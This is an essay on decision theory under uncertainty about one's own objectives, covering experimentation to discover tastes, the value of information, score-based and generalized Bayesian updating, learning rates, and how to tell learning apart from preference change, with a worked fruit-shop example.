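All these replies presuppose that there are propositions about value. Lewis thought that if so, some of them would presumably be true, and the true ones would be objective truths about ethics. Realists welcome that conclusion. They hold that "health matters more than enjoyment" is true or false whatever the shopper wants, and that she can be wrong about it even after a lifetime of reflection. But there could be such propositions without any of them being true. Oddie suggests that they might all be indeterminate, and Bradley and Stefánsson add that every claim that something is good or not good might be false. If every such claim were false, an agent who knew this and satisfied the desire-as-belief thesis would want nothing.

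Broome describes Humeans as holding that people's desires ultimately determine what is good. A Humean can therefore treat "health matters more" as a hypothesis about what the shopper would want after careful thought. Humeans can even accept that rationality requires desires to match beliefs about value, because this requirement does not imply that a belief could move the shopper to act without a desire.

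In the banana example, θ is most naturally the psychological fact of whether she enjoys bananas. Learning it changes what she buys because she already wants a lunch she will enjoy, so the belief has not replaced a desire here. A single fixed function of the fruit and her taste describes what she wants, and her taste is an unknown fact like the fruit's ripeness.

The same treatment works for health and enjoyment only if she already has a settled attitude to discover. If she has none, and the realist is also wrong, neither "health matters more" nor "enjoyment matters more" is true. Adding "they matter equally" would not make the set complete, and equal priors would divide all her probability among three claims, none of which is true.

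## Choosing in order to learn what one wants

If the shopper has a settled taste for bananas but does not know what it is, the obvious way to find out is to eat one. At equal priors, the banana has an expected utility of 4 and the apple 5, so choosing the banana today means giving up 1 unit of expected utility for evidence she can use at later lunches. Cyert and DeGroot describe early purchases of this kind as an investment in information.

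### Working backwards from the last lunch

Suppose she will buy lunch today and tomorrow, and the shop's bananas are always equally ripe, though she does not know how ripe that is. Her purchase today, a, leads to some observation z, and tomorrow she makes a second purchase, b. She has to solve tomorrow's problem first. For each observation she might have made, tomorrow's best purchase is worth

W(a, z) = max over b of [P(θ₁ | a, z) · u(b|θ₁) + … + P(θₙ | a, z) · u(b|θₙ)]

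Today she should choose the a with the highest value of

P(θ₁) · u(a|θ₁) + … + P(θₙ) · u(a|θₙ) + E[W(a, z)]

where the last term averages W(a, z) over the observations that a might produce. In her case each θ stands for one of the four joint hypotheses about ripeness and liking.

She learns nothing about bananas from eating an apple, so two apples are worth 5 + 5 = 10. Suppose she learns as much from eating a whole banana as from one taste. With probability 0.375 it is pleasant, and she buys another tomorrow, which by then is worth 7.067 to her. Otherwise she goes back to apples. Tomorrow's lunch is then worth 0.375 × 7.067 + 0.625 × 5 = 5.775. Today's banana is worth 4, so the two lunches together are worth 9.775. She should eat apples on both days, though the difference is only 0.225.

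With three lunches to come, she should start with the banana. If it is pleasant, she has another on the second day, and if that is pleasant too, a third. Two pleasant bananas in a row have probability 0.2375 and would raise her estimate to 8.99, so the third lunch is worth 0.2375 × 8.99 + 0.7625 × 5 = 5.95. All three lunches together are worth about 15.72, against 15 for three apples. Her beliefs about bananas are the same as before, but she has one more lunch at which to use what she learns.

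Houlding shows how the number of lunches matters in a simpler case, where a person chooses an apple or a banana at each lunch. An apple is worth 1. A banana is worth 2 if she likes bananas and 0 if she does not, and eating one tells her which. If the probability that she dislikes them is p, starting with a banana has an expected value of p(n − 1) + 2(1 − p)n over n lunches, while eating only apples is worth n. She should therefore start with a banana whenever p is less than n/(n + 1). This threshold is 1/2 for a single lunch but 10/11 for ten, so with ten lunches ahead she should try a banana even if she is 90 per cent sure that she dislikes them. She should not put it off, because the information is worth less when fewer lunches remain.

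The prospect of learning can be a reason to leave things as they are. In another of Houlding's examples, a manager has an unreliable machine and does not know how much its unreliability matters to her. She can replace it in any of three periods, at a price that falls from 1.5 to 1 and then to 0.5. She currently estimates that keeping the old machine means a loss of 0.51 per period, so replacing it at once has a slightly lower expected loss than any other fixed plan. But after one period she will know whether the unreliability bothered her more or less than she expected. If she waits until then and replaces the machine only if the unreliability bothered her more, her expected loss is about 1.4, compared with 1.5 for replacing it at once.

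These calculations quickly become unmanageable, because the agent needs a plan for every history she might observe. One of Houlding's examples has only three decisions but 10,000 possible histories of observations before the last one. He considers this the greatest obstacle to using adaptive utility on real problems.

### Good's theorem

A free taste is worth 5.775 − 5 = 0.775 to a shopper making a single purchase. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free evidence can never have a negative value. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces the idea to Savage's book and, before that, to two unpublished manuscript pages that Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

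Let E₁, …, Eₘ be a complete set of possible observations, and let a* be the act that is best for her now. After observing Eₖ she will choose whichever act is best by then, and that act is at least as good as a*:

max over a of EU(a | Eₖ) ≥ EU(a* | Eₖ)

Multiplying both sides by P(Eₖ) and summing over all observations turns the left side into the expected utility of looking first and then choosing. By the martingale property, the right side becomes EU(a*), the expected utility of choosing now. Looking first is therefore at least as good. The two are equal exactly when a* would still be a best choice after every observation with positive probability, so evidence that could not change her choice adds no expected utility.

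Information is therefore not always most valuable when the agent is most uncertain. If the shopper likes bananas with probability p and the probability of ripeness stays at 1/2, a banana is worth 1 + 6p to her and an apple is worth 5. Finding out whether she likes bananas is then worth 2p when p is below 2/3 and 4(1 − p) when it is above. The value is highest, at 1.33, when p is 2/3, because she is then indifferent between the fruits.

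The proof requires a fixed objective because it uses the same utilities before and after the observation. The theorem still holds when she is uncertain about the objective, because tasting changes only the probabilities of the four hypotheses, not the utilities under them. If tasting changed those utilities, she would later choose by a different function from the one she uses to judge the plan today, and the theorem could fail.

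The observation must also not change the outcomes of her acts. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz gives the case of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first read a summary of the novel's plot. The summary is free, but it would spoil the novel. He traces part of the trouble to how the theorem's proof describes evidence. The reader would learn both who the villain is and that she now knows it, and the second fact ruins the suspense.

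She must also be certain that she will conditionalise on what she learns and then choose the best act. The result fails for Skyrms's compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst option. The evidence need not be certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in poor light. Skyrms proves a more general result, in which it is enough, in effect, for the agent's present probabilities to equal the average of the ones she expects to hold later.

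The theorem holds in Savage's kind of decision theory but fails in Jeffrey's, which weights outcomes by their probability given the act. Skyrms shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem. You can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent one that holds $1,000. A good predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Under Jeffrey's theory, you should take only the opaque box. If you could look inside first, you would take both boxes whatever you saw. Expecting to take both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so you would refuse to look.

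Schwarz argues that even causal decision theory, which many philosophers prefer because of Newcomb's problem, allows exceptions to the theorem. Suppose a psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes she thinks you would pick without any evidence. If you trust her, you expect a dollar. If you first read a note that names the right box with probability 0.9, you would follow it and expect only 90 cents. Both cases are good objections to the theorem as a general truth, but they depend on somebody having arranged the prizes by predicting the choice, which nobody has done in the fruit shop.

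### The value of each answer

The shopper could learn about the fruit, about herself, or about both before she makes a single purchase.

| What she learns first | Expected utility of her choice | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Whether the banana is ripe | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| How one taste strikes her | 5.775 | 0.775 |
| Whether she likes bananas | 6 | 1 |
| Both ripeness and liking | 6.25 | 1.25 |

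If she learns only whether she likes bananas, she buys the banana if she likes them, for an average value of 7, and the apple otherwise, which gives 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6. If she learns only whether the banana is ripe, she buys it if it is ripe, for an average value of 6, and the apple otherwise, which gives 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5. If she learns both, she buys the banana only when it is ripe and she likes bananas, which gives 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25.

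The separate values of 1 and 0.5 add up to 1.5, which is more than the 1.25 that both answers are worth together. Houlding shows that the value of both equals the value of one answer plus the expected extra value of the other once she has the first. If she first learns that she likes bananas, learning whether the banana is ripe is worth another 0.5, because she can avoid an unripe one. If she learns that she doesn't, it is worth nothing, because she will buy the apple anyway. The expected extra value is therefore 0.25, and 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If she learns about ripeness first, the sum is 0.5 + 0.75, which is also 1.25.

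Two answers can also be worth more together than apart. Suppose an apple were worth 8. The banana would be worth at most 7 if she learned only about her taste and at most 6 if she learned only about ripeness, so neither answer alone would change her choice or have any value. Both together would be worth 0.25 × (10 − 8) = 0.5, because they would identify the one case in which the banana is better. An agent who evaluates the questions one at a time could therefore wrongly decline both.

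Uncertainty about the objective can also make facts about the world useless. In an example adapted from Houlding, an agent must choose between two closed bags, one holding an apple and the other a banana. The fruit she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. If she knows which fruit she prefers, learning which bag it is in raises her expected utility from 0.5 to 1. If she thinks she is equally likely to prefer either fruit, learning what is in each bag leaves it at 0.5. Houlding also gives an opposite case, in which the information loses value as the agent becomes surer of her tastes, because she is becoming surer that the two prizes are equally good.

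All these values depend on the common scale. If we multiply every utility under "dislikes bananas" by 0.1, learning whether she likes bananas is worth only 0.2, because buying a banana she dislikes would then reduce her utility only slightly.

### Trial aversion

Two people can have the same probabilities over θ and still differ in how willing they are to try something new. In Houlding's example, θ is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. A person with θ = 1 prefers apples, one with θ = 2 is indifferent, and one with θ = 3 prefers bananas. The apple's utility is always 1, and Houlding considers three ways the banana's utility might depend on θ.

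| Utility of the banana | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 | Average | Houlding's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ − 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Trial neutral |
| e^θ − e² + 1 | −3.67 | 1 | 13.70 | 3.7 | Trial seeking |
| ln(θ/2) + 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.9 | Trial averse |

An agent is trial averse towards an option if the option's utility at the average value of θ is higher than its adaptive utility. In the last row, the possible disappointment is larger than the possible pleasant surprise, so she should choose the apple, even though she would be indifferent at the average θ. Houlding models this definition on risk aversion, which concerns how utility curves as money increases. He measures trial aversion by how utility curves as θ increases.

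The analogy is weaker than it looks because amounts of money have a natural unit, while the values of θ are only labels for candidate objectives. If we labelled each candidate by the utility it gives the banana, all three agents would be trial neutral and would still make the same choices. So trial aversion, as defined, describes how the possible gains and losses compare under the chosen labels, not an extra dislike of the unknown.

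It need not stop her from experimenting either. If one banana settles the question, every later lunch is worth (1 + 1 + 1.41)/3 = 1.14 on average to the trial-averse agent, because she can go back to apples if she is disappointed. The first banana is worth about 0.10 less to her than an apple, but each later lunch is worth 0.14 more on average, so she should try it if she has at least two lunches left, including the trial.

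### What choices between menus reveal

An observer sees only purchases and has to work out whether the shopper is experimenting. Cooke represents her choices as pairs (c, A), where c is what she consumes today and A is the menu she will choose from tomorrow. In the simplest case, the value of a pair is

W(c, A) = E[u(c)] + δ · E[max over b in A of E[u(b) | u(c)]]

where δ is the weight she gives to tomorrow. The expectations run over the utility functions that might be hers, and she learns the exact utility of c by consuming it.

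The four hypotheses about bananas give four different utilities, so in this model she would know which is true after eating one banana. If tomorrow's menu has only soup, she cannot use that knowledge and buys an apple today. If it has both fruits, the knowledge adds 1.25 to tomorrow's expected utility. An apple today then gives 5 + 5δ over the two days and a banana gives 4 + 6.25δ, so she buys the banana if δ is above 0.8. Cooke defines experimentation by this kind of switch, in which a person reverses today's choice only because tomorrow's menu has changed.

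A love of variety might also explain the switch, since someone who wants an apple tomorrow may prefer something else today. Cooke rules this out by requiring that today's consumption not affect the value of a single-item menu, a condition an observer can check by offering such menus.

A person's choice of menus can also show that she expects one experience to teach her about another. In Cooke's example, Alice will use the ride service Lyft today and can choose between a bus and Lyft's rival Uber tomorrow. If she refuses to commit to either now, even though she will try neither today, she probably thinks that her tastes for Lyft and Uber are correlated.

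Switches like the shopper's reveal only part of what she thinks possible. Cooke proves that the rest can be learned from her choices among certain small menus, which he compares to financial options. Suppose tomorrow's menu has a banana and a gamble whose utility, x, she already knows. If she eats a banana today, she will know which is better and choose it tomorrow. The menu is then worth (10 + 4 + 3 + 3)/4 = 5 if x is 3 and (10 + 5 + 5 + 5)/4 = 6.25 if x is 5. By varying x, an observer could work out which utilities she thinks the banana might have and how probable she thinks each one is. This method needs far less data than ranking every possible menu, but ordinary sales records rarely include even these choices.

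### How people experiment

Marketing researchers have had to work from purchases alone. Erdem and Keane (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, modelled how American consumers choose between brands of liquid detergent. The buyers are unsure of each brand's attributes and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule on noisy signals from using the brand and seeing its advertisements. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* compares myopic and forward-looking buyers. A myopic buyer maximises expected utility for the present purchase, so she tries an unfamiliar brand only if it already looks best. A forward-looking buyer maximises expected utility over a planning horizon and may accept a worse detergent now to make better purchases later. To estimate the forward-looking model, Erdem and Keane used simulation and interpolation to solve the kind of problem that limited Houlding to three decisions.

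According to *Learning Models*, a review of this literature, their model could produce both trial purchases made to gain information and loyalty to familiar brands. Houlding quotes their finding that buyers were averse to variation in brand attributes, which discouraged them from trying unfamiliar brands. He would call this trial aversion. But since the buyers were learning about the product, the study is more relevant to experimentation in general than to the discovery of tastes.

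In their experiment for *Preference Discovery*, Jason Delaney, Sarah Jacobson and Thorsten Moenig controlled what subjects could learn. They recruited 646 people online, who spent a budget on bread and ten fictional fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. A unit of bread was always worth 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but subjects at first saw only a guess, which was the true value plus a random error of up to 25 or 49 points in either direction. Buying one unit of a fruit revealed its true value. Each fruit was on sale in only some rounds, and subjects were paid for their points at the end.

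| At the end of the experiment | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects who had tried everything | 15.9% | 50.2% |
| Subjects who had tried everything better than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |
| Points earned in the last round, as a share of the maximum | 90.7% | 95.4% |
| Average error in believed values | −2.9 | −2.0 |

Subjects with more time learned more, but they did most of their learning early. Of those with 20 rounds, 86 per cent bought nothing new in the last three. That could be sensible, since information is worth little when the game is nearly over. But about a third of them had tried every fruit whose starting guess was above 65 and had missed at least one that was better than bread. They had no reason to try it unless they valued the information for later use. Even on a stricter test that allows for this value, 12.4 per cent were in that position, and they would probably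 have kept losing points in a longer game. Cyert and DeGroot had expected that a consumer would usually learn her utility function very precisely.

The subjects did not follow the recursion closely. Those with 20 rounds ahead had more reason to explore at the start than those with 10, yet they tried fewer of the available goods in the first round. In 21 per cent of choices, subjects bought a good they had already tried when one they knew to be better was available. An observer who assumed that every change of purchase was an experiment would be wrong quite often.

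The errors in the table are negative because a subject who overrates a fruit buys it and learns its value, while one who underrates it leaves it untried. After 20 rounds, the starting guesses for untried fruits were on average 15.3 points too low. Delaney and his colleagues call this a pessimistic bias, but a perfect Bayesian who knew how the values and errors arose would not have it. She would infer from a guess of 40 with an error of up to 25 that the true value was between 50 and 65, and would estimate it at 57.5. Her estimates for untried fruits would be right on average, though she would still miss some good ones.

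The experiment also gave people their tastes as numbers on a screen, so it tested whether they would try things but not whether they could recognise what they enjoyed. Real tastes are likely to be harder to learn.

The shopper can get stuck with a wrong ranking in the same way, without making any mistake. If the shop's bananas are ripe and she likes bananas, each one is worth 10 to her, but the first one still has a 1 in 10 chance of tasting unpleasant. If it does, her estimate falls to 2.16 and she goes back to apples, which she can keep eating without learning anything more about bananas. The expected utility of another banana is 2.84 lower than that of an apple. Even if eating it removed all her uncertainty, the information would be worth only 0.04 × (10 − 5) = 0.2 at each later lunch, so trying it would be worthwhile only if she had at least 15 more lunches afterward.

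## Revising the objective directly, without probabilities over objectives

Planning several lunches ahead soon became unmanageable for the shopper. *"Bayes' Theorem" for Utility*, by the economist Leigh Tesfatsion (1976), proposed a rule for recurring decisions that avoids most of this work. The agent keeps one score for each policy and revises the scores directly, without probabilities over candidate objectives. Tesfatsion intended the rule for problems where revenues and costs are fairly clear but nobody can describe the market's behaviour convincingly.

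Let a be a policy, x an outcome that might occur in a period, and u(x|a) the utility of x if the agent has followed a. (The bar here refers to a policy, not to a state of mind.) A policy's starting score is its expected utility, summed over all outcomes:

S₁(a) = Σ P(x|a) · u(x|a)

If xₙ is the outcome that occurs in period n, the new score is

Sₙ₊₁(a) = Sₙ(a) + u(xₙ|a)

The agent does this sum for every policy, including those she did not follow, and then follows the one with the highest score. To bring out the likeness to Bayes' rule, let Vₙ(a) be exp(Sₙ(a)), rescaled so that the values for all policies add up to 1. Then

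Vₙ₊₁(a) = Vₙ(a) · exp(u(xₙ|a)) / [Σ Vₙ(b) · exp(u(xₙ|b))]

where the sum runs over all policies b. Vₙ(a) has the place of the prior and exp(u(xₙ|a)) the place of the likelihood. A higher score always has a higher exponential, so both versions pick the same policy.

### Ordering bananas

Tesfatsion's illustration is a seller of a perishable good who has to keep reordering stock. Suppose the seller orders one, two or three crates of bananas each week. A crate costs 1 and sells for 3, and unsold crates rot. If he orders *a* crates and customers want *d*, his profit is 3 · min(*a*, *d*) − *a*. At first he thinks demands of 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely.

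| Crates ordered | Profit at demand of 1, 2, 3 | Starting score | After demand of 3 | After demand of 1 | After demand of 3, then 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Two | 1, 4, 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Three | 0, 3, 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

Ordering two crates and ordering three are tied at first. If demand in the first week is 3, he should order three crates next. If it is 1, ordering three ranks last, and one and two are tied.

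Suppose he had no view about demand and gave every order the same starting score. The starting scores wouldn't affect the ranking, so he would pick the order that would have earned the most so far. After a demand of 1, he would order one crate. Tesfatsion compares this with maximum likelihood, in which a statistician picks the hypothesis that makes the data most probable.

A uniform starting score also avoids the partition problem of uniform priors. Scores, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to a fixed total, so if the shopkeeper splits "three crates" into two policies, "three crates on Monday" and "three crates on Tuesday", each starts with the score that "three crates" had, and the other orders' scores don't change.

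### When the rule goes wrong

The rule assumes that the outcome does not depend on the policy. Suppose the shopkeeper can order only one or three crates, and his customers take a full shelf as a sign that the bananas are unpopular, so demand is 1 when he orders three crates and 3 when he orders one. One crate starts with a score of 2 and three crates with a score of 3, so he orders three. Demand is 1, and the scores become 4 and 3. He switches to one crate, demand rises to 3, and the scores become 6 and 9. He then orders three crates for two weeks, until one crate leads by 10 to 9, and the cycle repeats. Three crates keep regaining the lead because their score rises by the 6 they would have earned when demand is high, but demand is high only when he orders one. He earns 2 every third week and nothing in the other weeks, although ordering one crate every week would earn him 2 each time. Tesfatsion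 warns of this kind of endless switching in a footnote.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a similar exponential update for software that learns from rewards, where the policy affects what the learner observes. The update weights each observation by how likely the candidate policy was to take the actions that led to it, relative to the policy that actually took them. For the shopkeeper, this would mean judging an order of three crates only by the weeks in which he ordered three.

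He must also see the actual demand. If he orders one crate and sells it, he knows only that demand was at least one crate, so he can't work out what two or three crates would have earned.

The fee for switching must also be small. If he orders three crates and then sees a demand of 1, changing his order would gain him only one point, which is not worth a fee of 2. Tesfatsion suggests that the agent could subtract such a fee from the scores, but leaves it out of the rule.

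Finally, Tesfatsion requires the agent to measure utility from the same zero and in the same unit in every period. After demands of 3 and then 1, the shopkeeper should order three crates. If he recorded the second week's profits in a currency worth a quarter as much, the totals would be 12, 11 and 9, and he would order one. Changing the zero affects his choice only if he uses different zeros for different orders.

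### Losses in place of likelihoods

Statisticians reached the same exponential form from another direction. Suppose a researcher wants to know the median income in a town but has no model of how incomes vary, and therefore no likelihood. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, let her use a loss function l(m, x), which measures how badly a candidate value m fits an observation x. For a median the loss is |m − x|. She multiplies the weight of each candidate by

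exp(−w · l(m, x))

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The positive number w is the learning rate, which sets how strongly the data count against the prior. If the loss is −log P(x|m) and w is 1, this is Bayes' rule. If the candidates are policies, the loss is −u(x|a) and w is 1, it is Tesfatsion's rule.

To derive the formula, Bissiri and colleagues suppose she picks the new distribution by minimising its expected loss plus a penalty for moving away from the old one. They also require her to reach the same result whether she uses two observations together or one after the other. The penalty must then be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(new weight/old weight) under the new distribution.

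Bissiri and colleagues regard the resulting weights as beliefs. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, prove that the weights match an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to its scale and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise, the weights describe a rule for choosing.

To see why, suppose the shopkeeper adds a fourth policy, ordering nothing, which always earns 0. Ordering one crate earns 2 at every level of demand, so its weight relative to ordering nothing always rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Evidence can't favour one hypothesis over another whatever is observed, because the probabilities of the possible observations must add up to 1 under each hypothesis. The shopkeeper knows in advance which way his weights will move, so they lack the martingale property.

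McAlinn and Takanashi also show that a decision maker who maximises expected utility has no reason to spread his choices over several policies in proportion to their weights. He will choose the policy with the highest expected utility, or any mixture of those tied for highest. Someone who prefers a spread must have a further preference, such as a reluctance to depart from a default.

But spreading one's choices can be sensible. With a uniform starting score, Tesfatsion's rule is what computer scientists call Follow-the-Leader. In *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) measure its regret, its total loss minus that of the best single policy. If losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and one policy is better on average than the rest, the regret stops growing, because the lead changes only finitely often. But if one policy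 loses 1/2, 0, 1, 0 and so on while another loses 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the rule picks the policy that is about to lose 1 in every round after the first. Over 100 rounds, its regret is about 50.

The Hedge algorithm instead spreads its choices in proportion to exp(−w · past loss). For losses between 0 and 1, K policies and T rounds, its regret is at most

(log K)/w + wT/8

which is smallest at w = √(8 log K / T). With two policies and 100 rounds, w is about 0.24 and the regret is at most 5.9, even if an opponent chooses the losses. A very large w turns Hedge back into Follow-the-Leader. The best w therefore depends on whether the agent expects a stable world or a hostile one. De Rooij and colleagues also give a method that alternates between the two strategies and does well in both cases, up to a constant factor.

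### Setting the learning rate

The shopkeeper's choice can depend on the learning rate. After a demand of 1, one and two crates tied because the starting score and the week's profit counted equally. If he multiplies the profit by a learning rate w, the scores for one, two and three crates are 2 + 2w, 3 + w and 3. He should order two crates if w is below 1 and one crate if it is above 1.

In ordinary Bayesian inference the probability model fixes the scale. Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to choose w when there is no such model. One is to ask how many observations the prior is equivalent to. If the shopkeeper's starting score sums up ten weeks in a similar shop, w should be 1/10. Another is to match the loss he expects from the data with the loss he expects from the prior. Bissiri and colleagues advise against this second method when the prior is uniform, because w would then be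 zero and he would never learn anything.

*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) shows how much prediction can depend on w, a power applied to the likelihood. The usual value of 1 was never the best for prediction in ten sets of test data. In one set, lowering w from 1 to 0.4 reduced the error from 0.300 to 0.265, but lowering it further to 0.2 raised the error to 0.424.

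Checking a model's predictions against the data does not always help find the right learning rate. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that one such check cannot distinguish learning rates at all in a standard Gaussian linear model.

Tanaka (2026), in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, chooses the learning rate w so that the uncertainty about a quantity matches how much its estimate would vary from sample to sample. In simulations, 95 per cent intervals contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time, though somewhat less often for quantile regression. But the right rate can differ between quantities, so the user must first decide which quantity matters.

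Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) explain in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* why the agent cannot simply learn w from the data or, as they put it, why "one cannot learn how well one knows something". They use scores whose maximum, rather than sum, is 1. Lowering w never makes the data look less compatible with the prior, so an agent who picks the best-fitting w ends up with the smallest value allowed.

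### Scores for policies and changes of ends

The shopkeeper wants profit throughout, although Tesfatsion's title suggests that the agent learns what to want. After a demand of 3, his scores are 4, 7 and 9. Half of each is 2, 3.5 and 4.5, which are the expected profits if demands of 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. He would get the same probabilities by counting his original forecast as one observation and the week's demand as another. In this example, the rule therefore updates his forecast implicitly.

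This also explains why the rule works well in stable conditions. Tesfatsion proves that with finitely many policies and outcomes, the rule's choices become as good as those of an agent who fully updates her probabilities. The proof assumes that the utilities stabilize and that the agent's probabilities approach the observed frequencies. *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning* (2026) keeps the forecast explicit by placing a prior on the distribution of the data and using it to derive the best policy.

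In Tesfatsion's model, a policy can include a goal, such as a production target. The shopkeeper might switch between "never turn a customer away" and "never throw a banana out" as the scores change. But the scores still measure profit, so these goals are only means to profit.

Tesfatsion allows the utilities to differ from period to period because the agent's preferences have changed, but the rule does not specify when they should change or what to do with the old scores. Suppose that after demands of 3 and 1 the shopkeeper comes to dislike waste and counts each unsold crate as a further loss of 2. If he applies this loss only from now on, the scores are still 6, 8 and 9, and he orders three crates. If he recalculates his starting scores and both past weeks, they become 6, 5.3 and 3, and he orders one. He should recalculate, because he is choosing for next week and already cares about waste.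 He needs a record of past demand to do this, because the old totals alone are not enough.

### What could justify a change of ends

Suppose the shopkeeper wants a rule that tells him whether to start caring about waste. If he defends the rule by its results, he needs a standard for judging them, and that standard looks like another objective. He can then ask what justifies the standard, and so on without end.

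In *Subjective functions* (2025), the psychologist Samuel Gershman proposes such a higher objective for people and machines that choose their own goals. His agent values a goal by how much better she will do at it than she expects. If a goal is worth 0.8 to her and she estimates it at 0.3, its appeal is 0.5. Once her estimate is correct, the appeal is zero and she moves on to another goal.

Gershman accepts that in a narrow technical sense any other higher objective would be equally good. He prefers this one because it leads the agent to pursue a wide range of achievable goals and makes it hard for her to cheat by finding everything rewarding. But these criteria are another standard for judging objectives, so the regress continues one level up. He adds that agents who enjoy falling off cliffs do not survive long. That may explain why such agents are rare, but it gives an agent a reason to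 change only if she already wants to survive.

The regress would stop if one objective at the top never changed. Gershman points out that any agent of the kind he describes can be redescribed as having such an objective, by treating the agent's internal state as part of the state of the world. The shopkeeper might always have wanted a life he could be proud of, and have changed his mind only about whether waste is compatible with it. This explains many apparent changes of objective well, but it means the highest objective can never be revised.

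Perhaps the choice of standard matters less at each higher level. Bissiri and colleagues argue something similar about the learning rate w. An agent who treats w as unknown needs a further number to govern it, but they argue that this number is less crucial than w itself. The same isn't guaranteed for ends, but the shopkeeper can check. Let c be the extra loss he attaches to an unsold crate. After demands of 3 and 1, the recalculated scores for one, two and three crates are 6, 8 − 4c/3 and 9 − 3c. He should order three crates if c is below 0.6, two if it is between 0.6 and 1.5, and one if it is above 1.5. He can therefore order one crate without resolving the regress if every standard he takes seriously puts c above 1.5, but not if some put it near zero.

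A rule might also be justified by its consistency rather than its results. For example, we could require two observations to have the same effect together as they do one after the other. This requirement does not call for a higher objective, because it is not a goal that anyone maximises. It can rule out some ways of updating, but it holds both for a loss that counts waste and for one that ignores it, so it does not determine what the shopkeeper should care about.

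The most promising reply is that the shopkeeper can judge each of his ends by the others. He can ask whether disliking waste fits with his concern for his customers and his family, and later question those concerns too. No end is permanently exempt, and he never needs an outside standard. The justification is only relative to the ends he starts with, so two reasonable people may settle on different ends. And a shopkeeper who cares only about profit has no other end to judge it by.

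## When the objective changes instead of being discovered

A shopper who prefers bananas to apples after a month of eating bananas may have discovered a preference she already had, or eating the bananas may have created it. Bayes' rule covers only the first case, because it revises the probabilities of the candidate objectives but not the candidates themselves. She can partly tell the two cases apart before she eats anything by asking which way, if any, she expects her estimate of how much she likes bananas to move.

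### The drift test

If the shopper is only learning, her present estimate equals the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, as her estimate of 4 for the banana did before the free taste. Suppose instead that she expects to value the banana at 7 after the taste, however it tastes. She cannot regard this change as learning, because if she thought the taste would reveal that the banana had been worth 7 all along, she should already value it at 7. In general, an agent who expects her estimate to move in a known direction cannot believe she is only learning.

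A change can pass the test if its effects cancel on average. Suppose the taste will leave the banana worth either 7 or 1 to her, with equal probability. The average is still 4. Testing her whole set of probabilities instead of the average can detect this change. If she is certain today that the banana is worth 4, she gives "it is worth 7" a probability of 0, but she expects to give it 1/2 on average after the taste. Even this test misses some changes. Suppose she thinks a ripe banana is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 to her, and that an illness will swap the two values. Her probabilities will be the same after the illness as before, although her taste will certainly have changed.

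She can also fail the test without any change in her tastes. If she expects a salesman's flattery to raise her estimate, and knows that flattery is not evidence, then she expects to update badly. The test also requires a common scale across time, because measuring tomorrow's utilities in a smaller unit than today's would raise every positive estimate.

The test is also hard for an outside observer to apply, because its average uses the agent's own probabilities, which an observer seldom knows. If a thousand new customers all value bananas more after a month, their tastes may have changed, or they may have started out too pessimistic.

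Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, call a preference fundamental if no other preference grounds or justifies it. Their definition also helps with cases where information causes a preference to change. An outgoing person learns from a letter that someone he loved has died, and he loses his taste for parties. The news gives him no reason to think that parties are worse than he believed. It changed what he wants, so treating his new preference as a better estimate of the old one would be a mistake.

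### Why choices seldom settle the matter

In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that behaviour could be explained without assuming that people's fundamental preferences change. In their example, a heroin user always wants euphoria, but using heroin makes later euphoria harder to produce, so she needs more of the drug. Similarly, someone who gives up shoulder pads may always have wanted social distinction, which shoulder pads no longer provide.

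The drug user in Stigler and Becker's model can pass the drift test even if she foresees her addiction, because her ranking of complete histories stays the same. The test should therefore compare her estimates of complete histories, not of single doses or lunches.

Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that this strategy works everywhere. They think preferences are in the nervous system, which heroin acts on, so it would be surprising if heroin left all the fundamental ones unchanged. They also quote the philosopher Richard Bradley's complaint that the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed can be as ad hoc as the changes they replace. Franz Dietrich and Christian List add that describing every change as learning requires the agent to have beliefs and preferences about far more possibilities than seems psychologically plausible. These are good reasons to prefer one description to another, but they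 don't come from observed purchases, which can fit both.

### Brehm's experiment

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm tried to show that choosing something makes people like it more. Chen and Risen describe the usual form of his experiment in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*. A subject ranks a set of items, say fifteen art prints. She then chooses between two she ranked close together, often the 7th and the 9th, and ranks all fifteen again. The "spread" is the number of places the chosen print rises plus the number the rejected print falls. For decades experimenters found a positive spread and usually attributed it to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent attitudes. Someone who has rejected a print she liked can relieve the discomfort by liking it less.

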